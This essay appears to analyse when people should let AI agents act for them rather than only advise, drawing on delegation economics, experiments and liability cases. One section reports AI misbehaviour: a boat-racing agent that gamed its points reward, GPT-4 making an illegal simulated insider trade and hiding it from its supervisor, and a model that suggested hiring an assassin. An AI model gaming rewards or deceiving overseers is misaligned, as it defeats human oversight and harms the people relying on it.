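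One person can also make decisions for only so many AIs at once. If each decision takes her ten minutes and an AI working at the original speed needs one every 90 minutes, she could keep up with nine AIs. When each AI is ten times faster, it needs a decision every 9 minutes, and she can't keep up with even one. These figures ignore fatigue, so the real limit is presumably lower. A firm could hire more people, but it would then pay for ten minutes of somebody's time on every job. Managers have long faced a similar limit on how many subordinates they can supervise, known as the *span of control*. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI and calls for research on how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

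The person can still be involved in some of the jobs. If she looks at one job in ten, her part averages one minute per job, and the average job takes 10 minutes instead of 19. The pressure Gwern describes is to shorten her part, which can be done in several ways.

Gwern also argues that the person eventually makes the result worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and people, often weaker players, picked among them. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the other team's human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square. But a chess program has all the relevant information, whereas a policyholder may have information that an AI lacks, such as her plan to sell the car in March.

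### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also argues, on grounds other than speed, that an AI agent can always match or exceed a tool, Karnofsky's word for an advisory AI. The agent can act as a tool by only communicating, so it matches the tool where other actions don't help and does better where they do. He calls the proof trivial, but adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to make up for what it loses by trying things out.

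The proof also holds only if the agent wants what the user wants. More options never hurt someone who chooses well for herself, but they can hurt her when someone else chooses. An AI that can only recommend a two-year policy with a high commission has to persuade her to accept it, while one that can sign contracts can commit her to it without asking. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this formally. It calls the set of acts available to an AI its *reach*, and points out that greater reach changes which problems come up as well as how well the AI deals with them. A person could prefer the AI's choice on every kind of problem and still be right not to delegate, because an AI with more reach would get into worse problems, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. An advisory AI without her card details also cannot overspend,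 whereas she has to trust an agent that has them not to.

Gwern's second main argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and superhuman level only after playing against itself. Researchers call such choices actions, but most of these choices need no authority over anything outside the computer. He also cites YouTube, which began to choose recommendations by their later effects on viewers rather than by predicting the next video. One of the developers called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Viewers still decided what to watch, so the system remained advisory. These examples support letting an AI search, experiment and learn from rewards, but they don't show that it should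 also sign contracts and make payments.

One reply to Gwern accepts that people will build useful agents but argues that their intelligence comes from a very large model trained to predict fixed text. A developer could not make trillions of adjustments to a model if each had to wait for an action and its reward. In a chatbot such as GPT-3.5, learning to predict text took about 99.9 percent of the computation, and a thin layer of later training made the model usable. That figure is dated, because developers have since put far more of their training into reinforcement learning. The point that the two stages are separable has held up better, since the same model can still serve as an adviser in one product and an agent in another. But this offers little reassurance to anyone hoping that AI will stay advisory, because if only a thin layer separates an adviser from an agent, developers can easily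 add it.

Spreadsheets and word processors are a different kind of counterexample. They do nothing until someone uses them, and in decades of competition no self-acting version has displaced them. One reason may be that people work out what they want while they build the spreadsheet, so they have no finished instruction to hand over at the start. Such tasks give people a reason to stay involved even when delay is expensive. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because a spreadsheet can remain a tool while an AI agent, rather than a person, operates it.

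Besides law and the fear of rare disasters, Gwern lists two things that may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents: unusual situations, and failures that would strike many systems at once, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones. He expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". That preference creates pressure to adopt agents, but the pressure may or may not be strong enough to overcome a law or a well-founded fear, depending on the task.

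### What a biased adviser holds back

An adviser with an interest in what a person decides often doesn't tell her everything the adviser knows. If she had all that information, her only loss from keeping the final decision would be delay. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an adviser reveals when the adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies the theory to financial advisers who earn commissions, and this version carries over easily to insurance.

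Let x be the right amount of cover for the policyholder, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adviser knows x. The policyholder chooses an amount a, and her loss is (a − x)². The adviser wants her to buy x + b, where b is his bias, here 0.1.

If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 0.1 to the truth. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2. Only a vague statement can therefore be credible. Sobel and Crawford proved that the adviser reveals only which of several intervals x lies in. At each boundary between intervals he must be equally happy with either message, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times his bias. With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. She buys 0.15 when he says "low" and 0.65 when he says "high". If he knows that x is exactly 0.3, he wants her to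 buy 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so he gains nothing by lying.

An interval of length w adds w³/12 to her expected loss, so if she listens to the adviser and decides herself, she loses (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, on average. With no advice she would buy 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average. If she let the adviser choose, he would buy x + 0.1 every time and her loss would be 0.1², or 0.010. This is about a third of her loss when she takes his advice and decides herself, even though she knows he is biased, because he uses everything he knows when he makes the decision.

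In *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, Heller (2026) computed the loss under the best advice for several biases. The other figures below follow from Ottaviani's formulas. In the last column, the adviser chooses but cannot pick any amount above 1 − b.

| Bias | Best advice | Adviser decides | Adviser decides under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0065 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
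| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Delegating the decision is better for her than keeping it until the adviser's bias reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. His advice is worthless once the bias reaches 0.25, but between 0.25 and 0.29 she still does better to let him decide. With the cap on his choices, delegation keeps its advantage until the bias reaches 0.5. A spending limit on an AI agent works in the same way, but to set it well she has to know roughly how large the bias is and its direction.

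The adviser's knowledge matters as well as his bias. Ottaviani also considers an adviser whose signal reveals x with probability t and is otherwise meaningless, and who can't tell which kind he has received. Her loss from delegating to him is (1 − t²)/12 + b². Delegation therefore beats deciding without advice only when b is below t/(2√3), so an adviser who is informed half the time can have only half as much bias as one who always knows x.

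Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that the result doesn't depend on these particular formulas. A person should delegate to a better-informed adviser, rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because the adviser has a reason to propose what she will accept, and his proposal then contains less of what he knows. This matters for AI agents that do everything but need a person's final approval, since that approval is a veto.

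### How far the result applies to AI

Dessein's adviser chooses his words to influence the policyholder. An AI's supplier may have the same motive, but the AI itself need not. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though this could change once agents routinely act for other people and organizations. If an AI reports x honestly and the policyholder has good reason to believe it, she can buy exactly x and lose nothing. Advice then beats delegation at every level of bias. An auditor who could certify that an AI's advice is the same whether or not its supplier earns a commission would remove this argument for letting the AI act. The policyholder could keep a veto over such an AI without losing any information, though it would take her time.

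It also matters whether the person knows the direction of the adviser's bias. Herrmann and colleagues object that the models of Dessein and others assume she knows the bias, which is unrealistic for AI. Ottaviani analysed a case in which she doesn't know its direction. If the adviser is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little, she can take his recommendation at face value except near the extremes, and her loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.0100 if he decides. Dessein's result is therefore more relevant to an AI whose supplier plainly profits from larger purchases than to one whose biases are unknown.

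It also matters that the policyholder could buy any amount of cover. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that when the choice is continuous, even a slight disagreement leads a person to adjust the recommendation, which gives the adviser a reason to distort it. Many real choices are between a few fixed options. If she can only renew or switch, a slight bias may not be enough to make her overrule the adviser, and following his advice gives the same result as letting him decide. Even then, advice can fail in a way that delegation can't, because she may expect the recommendation to be worthless and ignore it. The adviser then has no reason to find anything out, and neither of them can fix this by changing only their own behavior.

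The person in the model also has nothing of her own to contribute. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, she does know something. She thinks rain is as likely as not, and she can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. An AI forecasts a 60 percent chance of rain on days when it will certainly rain and 40 percent on days when it certainly won't, and she knows how underconfident it is. If a ticket costs 0.50, the AI buys only on rainy days, for an average gain of 0.25, while she would break even on average on her own. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the AI decide as by deciding without it.

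She would do better still by asking for the forecast. At a price of 0.90 the AI never buys, but she knows that a forecast of 60 percent means it will rain, so she buys when she hears it and gains 0.05 on average. At a price of 0.30 the AI always buys and gains 0.20 on average, while she would gain 0.35 by buying only on rainy days. In this example she does better by keeping the decision because she accounts for errors in the forecast that the AI does not.

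Herrmann and colleagues conclude from such cases that being willing to delegate every decision to an AI requires near-perfect agreement with its values and, in effect, with its beliefs. Delegating one kind of decision can be sensible despite considerable disagreement, if the AI is accurate enough on those decisions. So a user who would never trust an AI agent with all her affairs may still do well to let it renew her insurance.

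Many people, however, simply do what an adviser recommends. In Ottaviani's model, a person who always does so has delegated the decision without knowing it, and she can lose more than she would by delegating it outright. If the adviser has a bias b and can't tell her from the share p of his clients who discount his advice, he overstates by b/(1 − p). With a bias of 0.1 and half of the clients discounting, he overstates by 0.2, and those who follow him blindly lose 0.04 instead of the 0.01 they would lose by delegating outright. The others work out the truth and lose nothing. An AI supplier may be able to tell the two groups apart from their past behaviour, so sceptical clients may not keep the protection they have in this model.

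### Holding the right to decide and controlling the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided, which depends on who has the information. The policyholder keeps formal authority but has given away real authority. In the paper's model, a superior finds out which project is best with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior knows, she chooses. If only the subordinate knows, the superior accepts his proposal because it is better than choosing blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, although the superior always holds formal authority.

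If a policyholder finds the best policy herself one time in five, and her AI finds a good one nine times in ten, the AI effectively decides 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If she gets busier and finds the best policy only one time in twenty, the AI's share rises to about 86 percent, with no change in anyone's rights. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and faster AI brings both.

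Gwern points out that drivers may ignore Google Maps' directions, but so many follow them that it redirects traffic across whole cities, and he doubts that one can still call it a mere tool. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames their trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. An AI that shows a policyholder three insurance policies out of sixty has already made most of the decision. So the step from advice to action may be smaller than it looks, and a person who approves without scrutiny keeps less control than her signature suggests.

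In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a superior who gives a subordinate more real authority loses control, but the subordinate shows more initiative, because people put less effort into proposals that the boss is likely to overrule. An AI doesn't need this encouragement to search for policies, so one of the standard reasons for delegating no longer applies, while the loss of control remains.

The person, however, needs encouragement to make an effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can let either an employee or an AI decide. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants. The employee can learn about the options, but only through effort, and she has little reason to make that effort if she won't get to use what she learns. When the firm wants the effort, it is more likely to give her the authority,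 spend less on making the AI reliable, and accept an AI that may be biased. An article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger that people won't make the effort as falling "asleep at the wheel".

This is theory, without data, and a firm would rarely choose a worse AI on purpose. But it shows why a particular case is hard to judge. A firm that measures how much its employees add to an AI's decisions may find that they add very little, possibly because the AI has been making the decisions. The measurement doesn't show what employees would add if they made the decisions themselves.

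### Experiments with AI advice

All of these models assume that people use advice sensibly, apart from Ottaviani's blind followers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI didn't have, such as the patient's clinical history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' assessments on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

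The AI's predictions were useful, but the radiologists made two errors in using them. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how each error works. Before the AI or the radiologist assesses a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 50%.

A radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, and each estimates an 80 percent chance of illness. If both judgments rest on exactly the same features, the second adds nothing and the right estimate is still 80 percent. If the radiologist treats them as independent, she will multiply the two odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, or 94 percent, and be much too sure.

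The other error is to give the AI's evidence too little weight. If the two judgments are independent, with the radiologist at 60 percent and the AI at 10 percent, their odds are 3 to 2 in favour and 9 to 1 against. Together they give odds of 6 to 1 against, or a probability of about 14 percent. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, her estimate is 33 percent, and she may order treatment the patient doesn't need.

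Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected their results afterwards. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person with the AI's help. That condition leaves open the possibility that training would make assisted radiologists the best choice.

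Older experiments in other fields suggest the same. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, nearly all with AI systems that are now obsolete. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to decide something, while there were gains in tasks where they created something, such as a text. Working together also tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. AI has improved enormously since then, so it is presumably now better than the person at more decisions, though people may also have become better at using it.

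Economists had asked whether an adviser would reveal what he knows. In the radiology experiment, the AI withheld nothing and had no commission to earn, but the people it advised still didn't make full use of its information. For advice to be as good as delegation, the AI has to be honest and the person has to know how far to trust it, as the woman with the rain forecasts did.

### Dividing the cases

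Dividing cases between the AI and people avoids the mistakes people make when they combine the AI's judgment with their own. The gain depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which cases should go to the AI and which to people. In another invented example, the AI is confident about 70 of 100 cases.

| | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cases where the AI is confident | 68 | 62 |
| 30 cases where it is not | 22 | 25 |
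| All 100 | 90 | 87 |

The AI would get 90 of the 100 decisions right if it made them all, while people would get 87 right, with or without AI advice, if that advice doesn't help them on average. Giving the AI the 70 cases and people the other 30 gets 93 right and takes less time. If each case took the AI 9 minutes and the person 10, like the job at the start, the average would fall from 19 minutes to 12, because the person would work on only three cases in ten.

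Dividing the cases also addresses part of the problem that Athey and colleagues describe. A person who decides 30 cases on her own has a reason to study them, which she lacks when an AI has already answered all 100. But the gain in accuracy depends entirely on the second row of the table. If the AI improved to 26 right out of 30, people would no longer add anything, and the firm would do best to let the AI decide every case.

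The right division of decisions between people and AI therefore changes as AI improves. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes older theories of delegation for not considering organizations in which one of the decision-makers is an AI that keeps learning. It proposes that the organization continually raise or lower the AI's authority as evidence about its decisions accumulates, instead of fixing that authority beforehand. But under any such scheme, once the AI handles a type of case alone, nobody sees what a person would have decided. The organization would have to keep sending a sample of those cases to people, without showing them the AI's answer, and pay for that work even in years when it changes nothing.

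The argument for leaving some cases to people rests largely on what they know that the AI doesn't. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues give this contextual information as the reason full automation may not be the best policy. People can share some of it with the AI. A hospital can provide the patient's history, and a policyholder can mention in her first instruction that she plans to sell the car. But this adds another handoff at the start of the task, and the policyholder can share only what she thinks to mention before she has seen the options.

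## The hazards of handing over a task, and who should then carry it out

The more a user tells an AI agent about herself, the better it can act for her and the harder it becomes to replace. This information is a specific investment in Williamson's sense if it loses its value when she changes supplier. His other two attributes of transactions also matter. Uncertainty matters because instructions never cover every case, and frequency matters because safeguards cost money to set up, which is easier to justify for a task that recurs.

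### What ties a user to one agent

Suppose the policyholder has spent ten hours over several years correcting her agent's choices. Her time is worth $30 an hour, and a rival agent would need all the same corrections. Her supplier can then charge her up to $300 more than the rival, in total over the years she expects to stay, before she would gain by switching. Hold-up can also take the form of worse service. If the supplier dropped a feature she relies on, she would stay as long as the loss cost her less than $300.

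Firms face the same problem with software. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, compares buying finished business software with having staff build it using AI coding agents. A firm that builds its own still depends on an AI model supplier, but Klotz considers this dependence weaker than dependence on a software seller, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the firm keeps the code. Bought software often holds the firm's data in the seller's own formats, and AI features that adapt to each customer make it even harder to leave. This suggests that the memory and workflows around an AI agent tie a user to it more than the model does. *The Headless Firm* (2026) similarly argues that although AI makes it cheaper for companies to buy from outsiders, large parts of a firm can stay together because later work depends on records that are costly to move.

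A user who can export her agent's record is less dependent on its supplier, though perhaps still somewhat dependent. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, uses the term "contextual transaction cost" for the cost of keeping information about a task usable as it passes between AI agents, their memories and their tools. Part of that cost is the detail lost when the information is summarized. Liu studies agents that work together rather than competing suppliers, but a user who moves her record to a rival faces much the same loss. For example, a note that she "prefers a low excess" omits that she preferred it in a year when she had no savings. She can measure how specific her investment is to her current agent by giving a rival agent the exported record and a few old tasks, then counting the corrections it needs.

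The ability to check an agent's work may also be a specific investment, in Williamson's sense of one tied to a particular relationship. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that firms should keep this work in-house because it takes expertise, as when a physician notices a wrong dose. This stretches Williamson's term, because a physician who can spot a wrong dose can do so in any hospital, and a hospital could buy that specialized skill from outside. The argument works better for checks that depend on knowledge of a particular firm, such as which of its customers always pay late.

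### How well the theory has predicted what firms make and buy

Economists have long tested Williamson's prediction that firms take over stages of production that require highly specific investments. In 1982 Kirk Monteverde and David Teece examined 133 components of cars made by General Motors and Ford. They used the engineering effort spent designing each component as a measure of specificity, reasoning that whoever does this work acquires know-how that makes them hard to replace. The carmakers were more likely to produce a component themselves if it took more engineering effort. This result is about know-how rather than machinery, so it is fairly close to the case of an agent that has learned its user's habits. But the carmakers may also have kept the difficult components because they were better at making them.

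Many similar studies followed. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) survey the evidence on which stages of production and sale firms own. They warn that researchers had not always handled the statistical problems well, but find the evidence as a whole often strong enough to overcome much of their scepticism. This verdict covers several theories. Tests of transaction cost economics come mostly from decisions about whether to make or buy inputs, while studies of manufacturers that open their own shops rely mainly on theories of effort and incentives. Those theories correctly predict that manufacturers leave more outlets to independent owners where the owner's effort matters more, but their record is mixed. The simplest incentive model also implies that manufacturers use salaried managers more where sales are riskier, because a salary protects the manager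 in bad years, and the studies find the opposite.

Klotz also reports a review of 191 articles on outsourcing information technology. In those articles, the most consistent predictors of what firms kept in-house were asset specificity, strategic importance and an uncertain environment. Firms that outsourced mainly to cut costs were less satisfied than those that did so for strategic reasons.

Most of this research compares firms' choices with rough proxies for contractual trouble, such as engineering effort, and few studies check whether integrating helped the firms that did it. There is therefore good evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts, but less evidence that they benefit from doing so. The studies also compare one company with another, both staffed by people. They give users a reason to take specific investments in an AI agent seriously, but they don't show how large the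 effect would be.

### Instructions that cannot cover every case

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why instructions to an AI have gaps. They consider systems that learn to maximize a *reward*, a numerical score the designer sets. Designers leave things out of rewards for most of the reasons lawyers leave things out of contracts. They cannot think of every situation, writing everything down costs too much, and some things that matter cannot be measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and should not be treated as accidents.

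One of their examples is a robot that earns its reward by moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract pays per box and doesn't mention vases walks around it, because society in effect fills the gap in her contract. She knows that a court or an employer would treat "don't break things" as part of the agreement, that her reputation would suffer, and that she would feel bad.

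The example is from 2018, and an agent built on a current language model has learned enough from its training text to avoid a vase. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give harder versions. The boxes may contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, so nobody cares about the vase, or the patients may hold the vase sacred. General knowledge doesn't settle these cases, because the answer depends on the people involved. An agent may also have information about what most drivers want from car insurance, but not about what this particular driver wants.

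The risk of handing over a task grows with the number of things a person cares about. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent needs to know only how she weighs one against the other. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and dozens of other things. She may be unable to state all of these preferences consistently, and the agent may misread the ones she does state. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each preference right, it gets both of two preferences right 90 percent of the time, but all of twelve only 54 percent of the time. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for partners on their behalf. In the model, when enough characteristics matter, even slightly inaccurate copies that search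 an unlimited population do worse than a person who meets two candidates.

Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect the number of relevant preferences to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. They also expect home buying to be among the first markets where agents catch on, because people buy a house perhaps once a decade and know less than the professionals they deal with. Both predictions can hold if the agent searches and the buyer visits the houses and chooses. Car insurance is closer to selling a house, since price, excess and a few extras cover most of what people want.

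A user can write longer instructions, but writing them is also a transaction cost. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, treats a program's written specification as the contract that governs an AI coding system. Farrag considers the specification necessary because the same prompt can produce different code each time, so a gap in the specification causes different faults each time. Farrag's trial covered only three teams over four months, so it isn't strong evidence that the extra writing is worth the effort.

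A user may save effort by starting with short instructions and amending them later. A builder whose client changes her mind can demand more money, because the original contract entitles him to build what it describes. An AI agent makes no such demand, so the user only has to explain her changes. She can also tell the agent to ask when it is unsure, but it then has to recognize when it should be unsure. Neither method helps once the agent has done something she cannot undo.

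### Misaligned behaviour in place of opportunism

Williamson's contractors exploit gaps in a contract to serve their own interests, and an AI can have much the same effect without having interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" when the reward it pursues differs from what people want, so that it earns reward at their expense. They mention a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, with points as the reward. It learned to circle the same targets and collect points without ever finishing the race.

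Trouble is most likely when one part of a task is easy to measure and another is not. Economists have studied this problem in human workers. For example, a garage that pays its mechanics per repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs, because it can count repairs but cannot easily judge whether a diagnosis was honest. Similarly, an agent told to find cheap car insurance can compare prices exactly but cannot score the quality of cover as easily, so it may save money by cutting cover. The user could put less weight on price, or she could describe the wider purpose, such as staying properly insured until she sells the car. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this second approach to "selling the firm" to a contractor, who then cares about the whole result because he owns it.

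Some AI behaviour resembles the guile in Williamson's definition. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasons from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive. That model is long obsolete, but the experiment shows that an AI can conceal what it does without having an employee's motives. People also can't reliably predict an AI's faults from its training. Hadfield and Koh describe a language model that researchers had trained to write insecure code, and that then also suggested that a user with marital trouble hire an assassin.

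A firm that runs its own agent escapes the supplier's opportunism but keeps whatever faults training has left in the model.

### How large a loss cancels the saving

In the three-step example, the AI chain saved a person 19.8 minutes (15.6 instead of 35.4), which is worth $9.90 at $30 an hour. Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check catches every failure. If some errors get through, handing over stops paying once they cost more than $9.90 per result on average:

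extra share of accepted results that are wrong × loss from a wrong result > $9.90

The word "extra" is there because people also make mistakes. The next table applies the rule to two tasks, assuming both take the times in the example. The error rates and losses are invented.

| | Sales summary for a staff meeting | Payment to a supplier | Payment, with a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $9.90 | $9.90 | $8.90 |
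| Extra errors that get through | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss from each error | $30 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $3 | $50 | $5 |
| Net gain from handing over | $6.90 | −$40.10 | $3.90 |

A mistake in the sales summary takes someone an hour to fix, so handing over the summary would be worthwhile even if nearly a third of the results were wrong. A mistake in the payment sends money to the wrong account, and the firm doesn't get it back. Even an agent that is ten times as reliable loses the firm $40 per payment, and its error rate would have to fall below about 1 in 500 for handing over to be worthwhile. In the last column, the person spends two more minutes comparing the account number with the supplier's invoice. This catches nine errors in ten, which is enough to make handing over worthwhile. So even when the possible loss is large, a person doesn't have to do the whole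 task if a short check covers the part where the loss arises.

The table counts any attempt that passes the person's check as a success, since that is all she can observe. If the success rates in the original example are true and her check misses one bad result in ten, the chain produces about 21 more wrong results per hundred than the step-by-step arrangement. Handing over the task then saves money only if a wrong result costs less than about $55, even after counting what she saves by not retrying when she misses an error.

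The error rate is the hardest number to find. If an agent has made n payments without a known error, a user can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below 3/n. To establish a rate below 1 in 500, a firm would need about 1,500 payments without an error, which would take about a year and a half at twenty a week. Klotz notes that the abilities of AI systems often change within a quarter, so much of that record would come from a model the firm no longer uses.

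It takes longer still if errors are slow to come to light. A supplier who hasn't received a payment will complain within weeks, but a mistake in an insurance policy may emerge only after a crash. Catalini and colleagues include this delay in a formula for the cost of checking a task:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience

Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can foresee a result without waiting for it. But experience also raises the expert's wage, and if the wage rises faster than the expert's speed, checking becomes more expensive. The formula exaggerates the role of delay in some tasks. Reading an insurance policy takes perhaps half an hour, whether a crash comes next week or in ten years, but the delay takes away the chance to learn how often the agent gets policies wrong.

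Checking already takes a lot of time in software development. Farrag cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which completed code changes rose 98 percent and review time rose 91 percent, but what their organizations delivered did not improve. Another AI could do the checking, and if it caught nine errors in ten, it would do as well as the person in the last column above. However, Catalini and colleagues warn that two AI systems may share the same blind spots, in which case the second would approve exactly the errors that the first tends to make.

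### When a safeguard is worth setting up

Williamson's third attribute, frequency, determines whether a safeguard repays its cost. The second check in the table costs the firm $1 of a person's time per payment. Suppose software could do it equally well by comparing each account number with an approved list, and setting this up took eight hours, or $240. The firm would recover the cost after 240 payments, which takes twelve weeks at twenty payments a week. A policyholder who built a similar safeguard for one renewal a year would never recover it.

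The case against handing over rare tasks depends on who builds the safeguard. A person who arranges a renewal once a year may use an agent whose supplier handles thousands a day. The supplier can spread the safeguard's cost over all its customers and has enough cases to measure the error rate. Shahidi and colleagues similarly note that an agent handling a house purchase or a will can draw on the experience of millions of transactions, which no single customer has. Rare tasks may therefore suit a rented agent well, provided that the supplier has a reason to install the safeguards, which depends partly on who pays for the errors.

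### Who bears the loss

At present, the user usually bears the loss when an AI gets a task wrong. Klotz writes that companies that sell AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for whether the code is correct or lawful. If the program fails, the firm that commissioned it loses revenue and suffers damage to its reputation, and its officers may face legal liability.

The law also tends to hold people and firms responsible for the AI they use. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly all American states have adopted, provides that software can form a contract on a person's behalf even if no human reviewed the terms. A policyholder whose AI agent signs the wrong policy can therefore be bound by it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal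 rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In both disputes the AI only supplied information, but it would be odd if a firm were less responsible for an AI it had allowed to act.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, base their theory on the fact that work can move to an outside AI while responsibility stays where it was. They distinguish the *interface boundary*, where a user starts and directs a task, from the *accountability boundary*, where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it and answers for it. For each piece of work, they ask how much it costs to verify the result and whether responsibility for it can pass to another party.

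Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to buy work as a component if it is cheap to verify and responsibility for it can pass to the supplier, as with reading data off standard forms. If either condition fails, they expect one organization to keep control of the evidence, the review and the signature, even if an outside AI does some of the computing. A lawyer remains responsible for a brief even when she has verified every citation, and a physician remains responsible for a treatment even when an outside system recommended it. Many services contain both kinds of work, so a law firm might buy document searches from an AI company and keep legal opinions in-house. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples but do not test it on data.

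They also describe a hazard they call *rule debt*, which builds up slowly. One employee tells an agent to approve refunds below $200, another tells it to favour a certain supplier, and eventually the firm has dozens of rules that nobody owns, tests or compares with official policy. The firm is still responsible for the decisions the agent makes under those rules. If the rules exist only in one AI supplier's system, they also make it harder for the firm to leave that supplier.

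Firms can find it easier to pass on responsibility for an agent's errors. An insurer or the agent's supplier could promise to pay for them, and Catalini and colleagues expect such guarantees to become a large business. The $5,000 in the table therefore applies only if the contract leaves the firm with the whole loss. If the bank or the supplier would bear four fifths of it, the firm counts only $1,000 and hands over the payments once the error rate is below about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 500. Whoever bears the rest then has a reason to demand better checks, if they know about the risk and have any say. Where they don't, as with strangers harmed by an agent's mistakes, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents whose work nobody can afford to verify, because the firm keeps the gains and other people bear much of the loss.

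### A person, a rented agent or the firm's own

In Williamson's theory, a firm that finds it too hazardous to buy a service does the work itself. For office work, that used to mean employing someone. Now a firm can also run an AI agent on its own computers, using a model that the developer has released for anyone to download. The firm can therefore have a person do the task, rent an agent, or run its own.

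The third option is to run the model internally. According to Klotz, this avoids two problems with an outside supplier, which can see the firm's requirements, business logic and source code, and sets the price of every use. But freely available models lag behind the best commercial ones, internal systems get improvements later, and the firm still depends on somebody to develop the next model. It also needs staff who can operate and check the system, and Klotz thinks a firm below a certain level of skill should not try.

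Suppose, with invented figures, that the three-step task involves trade secrets. The firm estimates that leaks and hold-up would cost an average of $14 per task with a rented agent and $2 with its own. Its own agent is less reliable, so the person spends 20 minutes per task instead of 15.6. The internal system costs $20,000 a year, and the firm does the task 10,000 times a year.

| Cost per task | Person does all three steps | Rented agent | Firm's own agent |
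|---|---|---|---|
| Person's time | $19.50 | $7.80 | $10.00 |
| Leaks and hold-up | $0 | $14.00 | $2.00 |
| Internal system | $0 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Total | $19.50 | $21.80 | $14.00 |

The hazards justify not renting an agent. They would also seem to justify keeping the work with a person if the firm compared only the first two columns, but the firm's own agent is cheaper than either when the firm does the task more than about 2,700 times a year. Below that number, the person is cheapest. So hazards that come from the supplier keep the work with a person only where the firm does the task too rarely to justify running its own agent, or lacks the skill to run one. As freely available models improve and become easier to operate, this will be true in fewer cases.

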